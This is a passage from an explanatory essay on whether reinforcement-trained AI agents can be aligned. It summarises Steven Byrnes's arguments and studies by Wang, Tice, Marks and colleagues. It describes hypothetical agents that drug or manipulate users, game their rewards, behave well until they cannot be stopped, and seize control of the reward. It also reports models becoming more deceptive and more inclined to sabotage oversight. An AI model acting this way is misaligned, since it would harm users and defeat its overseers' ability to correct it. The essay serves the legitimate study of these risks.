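User feedback would correct some of this. A client who misses friends will complain, and the reward network can then include a term for social life. The drugs are harder to correct this way, because the client doesn't know about them and may report feeling pleasantly relaxed, so the agent's actions influence the feedback as well as the heart rate.

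### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but thinks this proposal would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die. In his version of the fitness assistant example, the assistant forces its user to exercise endlessly or straps the step counter to a paint shaker.

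He expects adjustable weights to make little difference. A reward network might be able to combine a hundred measurements using any weights. But if every combination rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough, no method of choosing among them can find a safe one. Making user satisfaction the final goal has the same flaw, because an agent could threaten or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

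Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by trial and error, switching off an agent that misbehaves and changing its reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. The agent would treat the correction as one more obstacle and avoid it by behaving well until nobody could stop it.

Byrnes doubts that such an agent could learn good conduct by living among people, the way a robot could learn the word "coffee" from them. In his example, a man named Ahmed stands in a queue and gets ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream and will queue if it wants some, but seeing this doesn't make it want to queue because others do. An agent could likewise learn that people object to being drugged, and use this knowledge to hide the drugs.

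Pretraining on text works differently, because a model learns to write the words it observes. Byrnes therefore treats the apparent kindness of today's language models as real but limited evidence of how they will behave. This difference is the best explanation of why imitating people might transmit values when merely observing them does not.

His view also qualifies the third step, because he doesn't think human examples are the only possible source. He believes most people care about others because the brain's reward system makes kindness and fitting in feel good. A designer could in principle write a reward that does the same for a machine, but nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works. He is trying to find out and thinks a solution probably exists.

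Byrnes quotes a partial answer that Silver gave in a podcast interview. Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being, and which noticed signs of distress, would change course as soon as its pursuit of paperclips began to upset people, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes objects that the hard part is writing a reward for "well-being" that an agent cannot satisfy in some unwanted way.

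A reader suggested in a comment on the post that the problem may be self-limiting. AlphaZero could become superhuman because nobody can cheat at chess by tampering with the score. In messier fields, an agent that games its reward will write code that passes the tests but doesn't work, so developers may have to solve the problem before their systems become powerful. Byrnes replied that an owner could give the reward by hand, only after confirming that the work had succeeded. That would be enough to produce a profitable agent, but the agent would still have a strong incentive to seize control of the reward once it could.

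The reward network could also be a language model that judges, in words, whether the client would object. Silver and Sutton's proposal allows a neural network as the reward, and nothing in it rules out one trained on human text. Human examples would then enter through the reward instead of the policy. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from June 2025, Byrnes expects the old failures to return because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. That reason would not apply to a language model used as the reward, but the model would still be a proxy, and an agent might learn to deceive it.

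Byrnes claims that every available reward is dangerous. He supports this with examples and a challenge to propose a safe one, but he doesn't prove it. His case is strong against the proposal as written, which doesn't specify how to prevent an agent from manipulating its feedback. It is much less clear how soon trial-and-error correction would stop working, since that depends on agents more capable than any built when he wrote.

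### What further reward training does

For current assistants, the practical question is how much of the text's influence remains after later training on rewards. Byrnes thinks models trained heavily on rewards for performance already show a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour, though he gives examples but no measurements.

Wang and colleagues trained copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers about code, health, law and car maintenance. The copies rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned on unrelated questions as training went on. Some produced reasoning that referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT".

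A reward contains much less information than a set of written answers, so Wang and colleagues infer that the reward probably brought out a character the model already had. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. GPT-4o showed no such difference when it was fine-tuned on written answers. The researchers suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

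That grader was designed to reward bad answers. More realistically, a model may learn to cheat on programming tasks because cheating passes the tests. When Wang and colleagues studied this on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but the model became more inclined to deceive people and sabotage oversight. Reward training can thus damage the good conduct that matters most for supervision while barely changing a model's answers to ordinary questions.

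Tice and colleagues provide evidence that training text can have a lasting influence on a model. They gave all four of their models the same further training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training text included descriptions of well-behaved AI.

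The good examples did not have to be there from the start. When the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, the finished assistant chose harmful options 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were included throughout. Adding the examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

But the model that had read about harmful AI conduct throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to remove in later training if the model has learned to represent it clearly. So pretraining has a lasting influence, but not always in the direction one would expect from the text.

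None of this further training used rewards for correct answers, the method that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The experiments at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, but they did not vary the models' pretraining text. To measure erosion directly, researchers would have to give models with different pretraining text the same long course of reward training and test their behavior along the way.

Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona account was as useful in 2025 as before, although developers greatly increased reward training that year. They still expect that much more reward training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no human-like character. As evidence that later training can add something new, they cite Donoway and colleagues, who found that small language models seemed to acquire chess skills their base models lacked.

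A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model*, drawing on the forecast *AI 2027*, also suggested that heavy reward training might distort a model's existing character instead of replacing it. The model might then keep the Assistant's manner while its priorities shifted, so a test of how it talks could miss the change.
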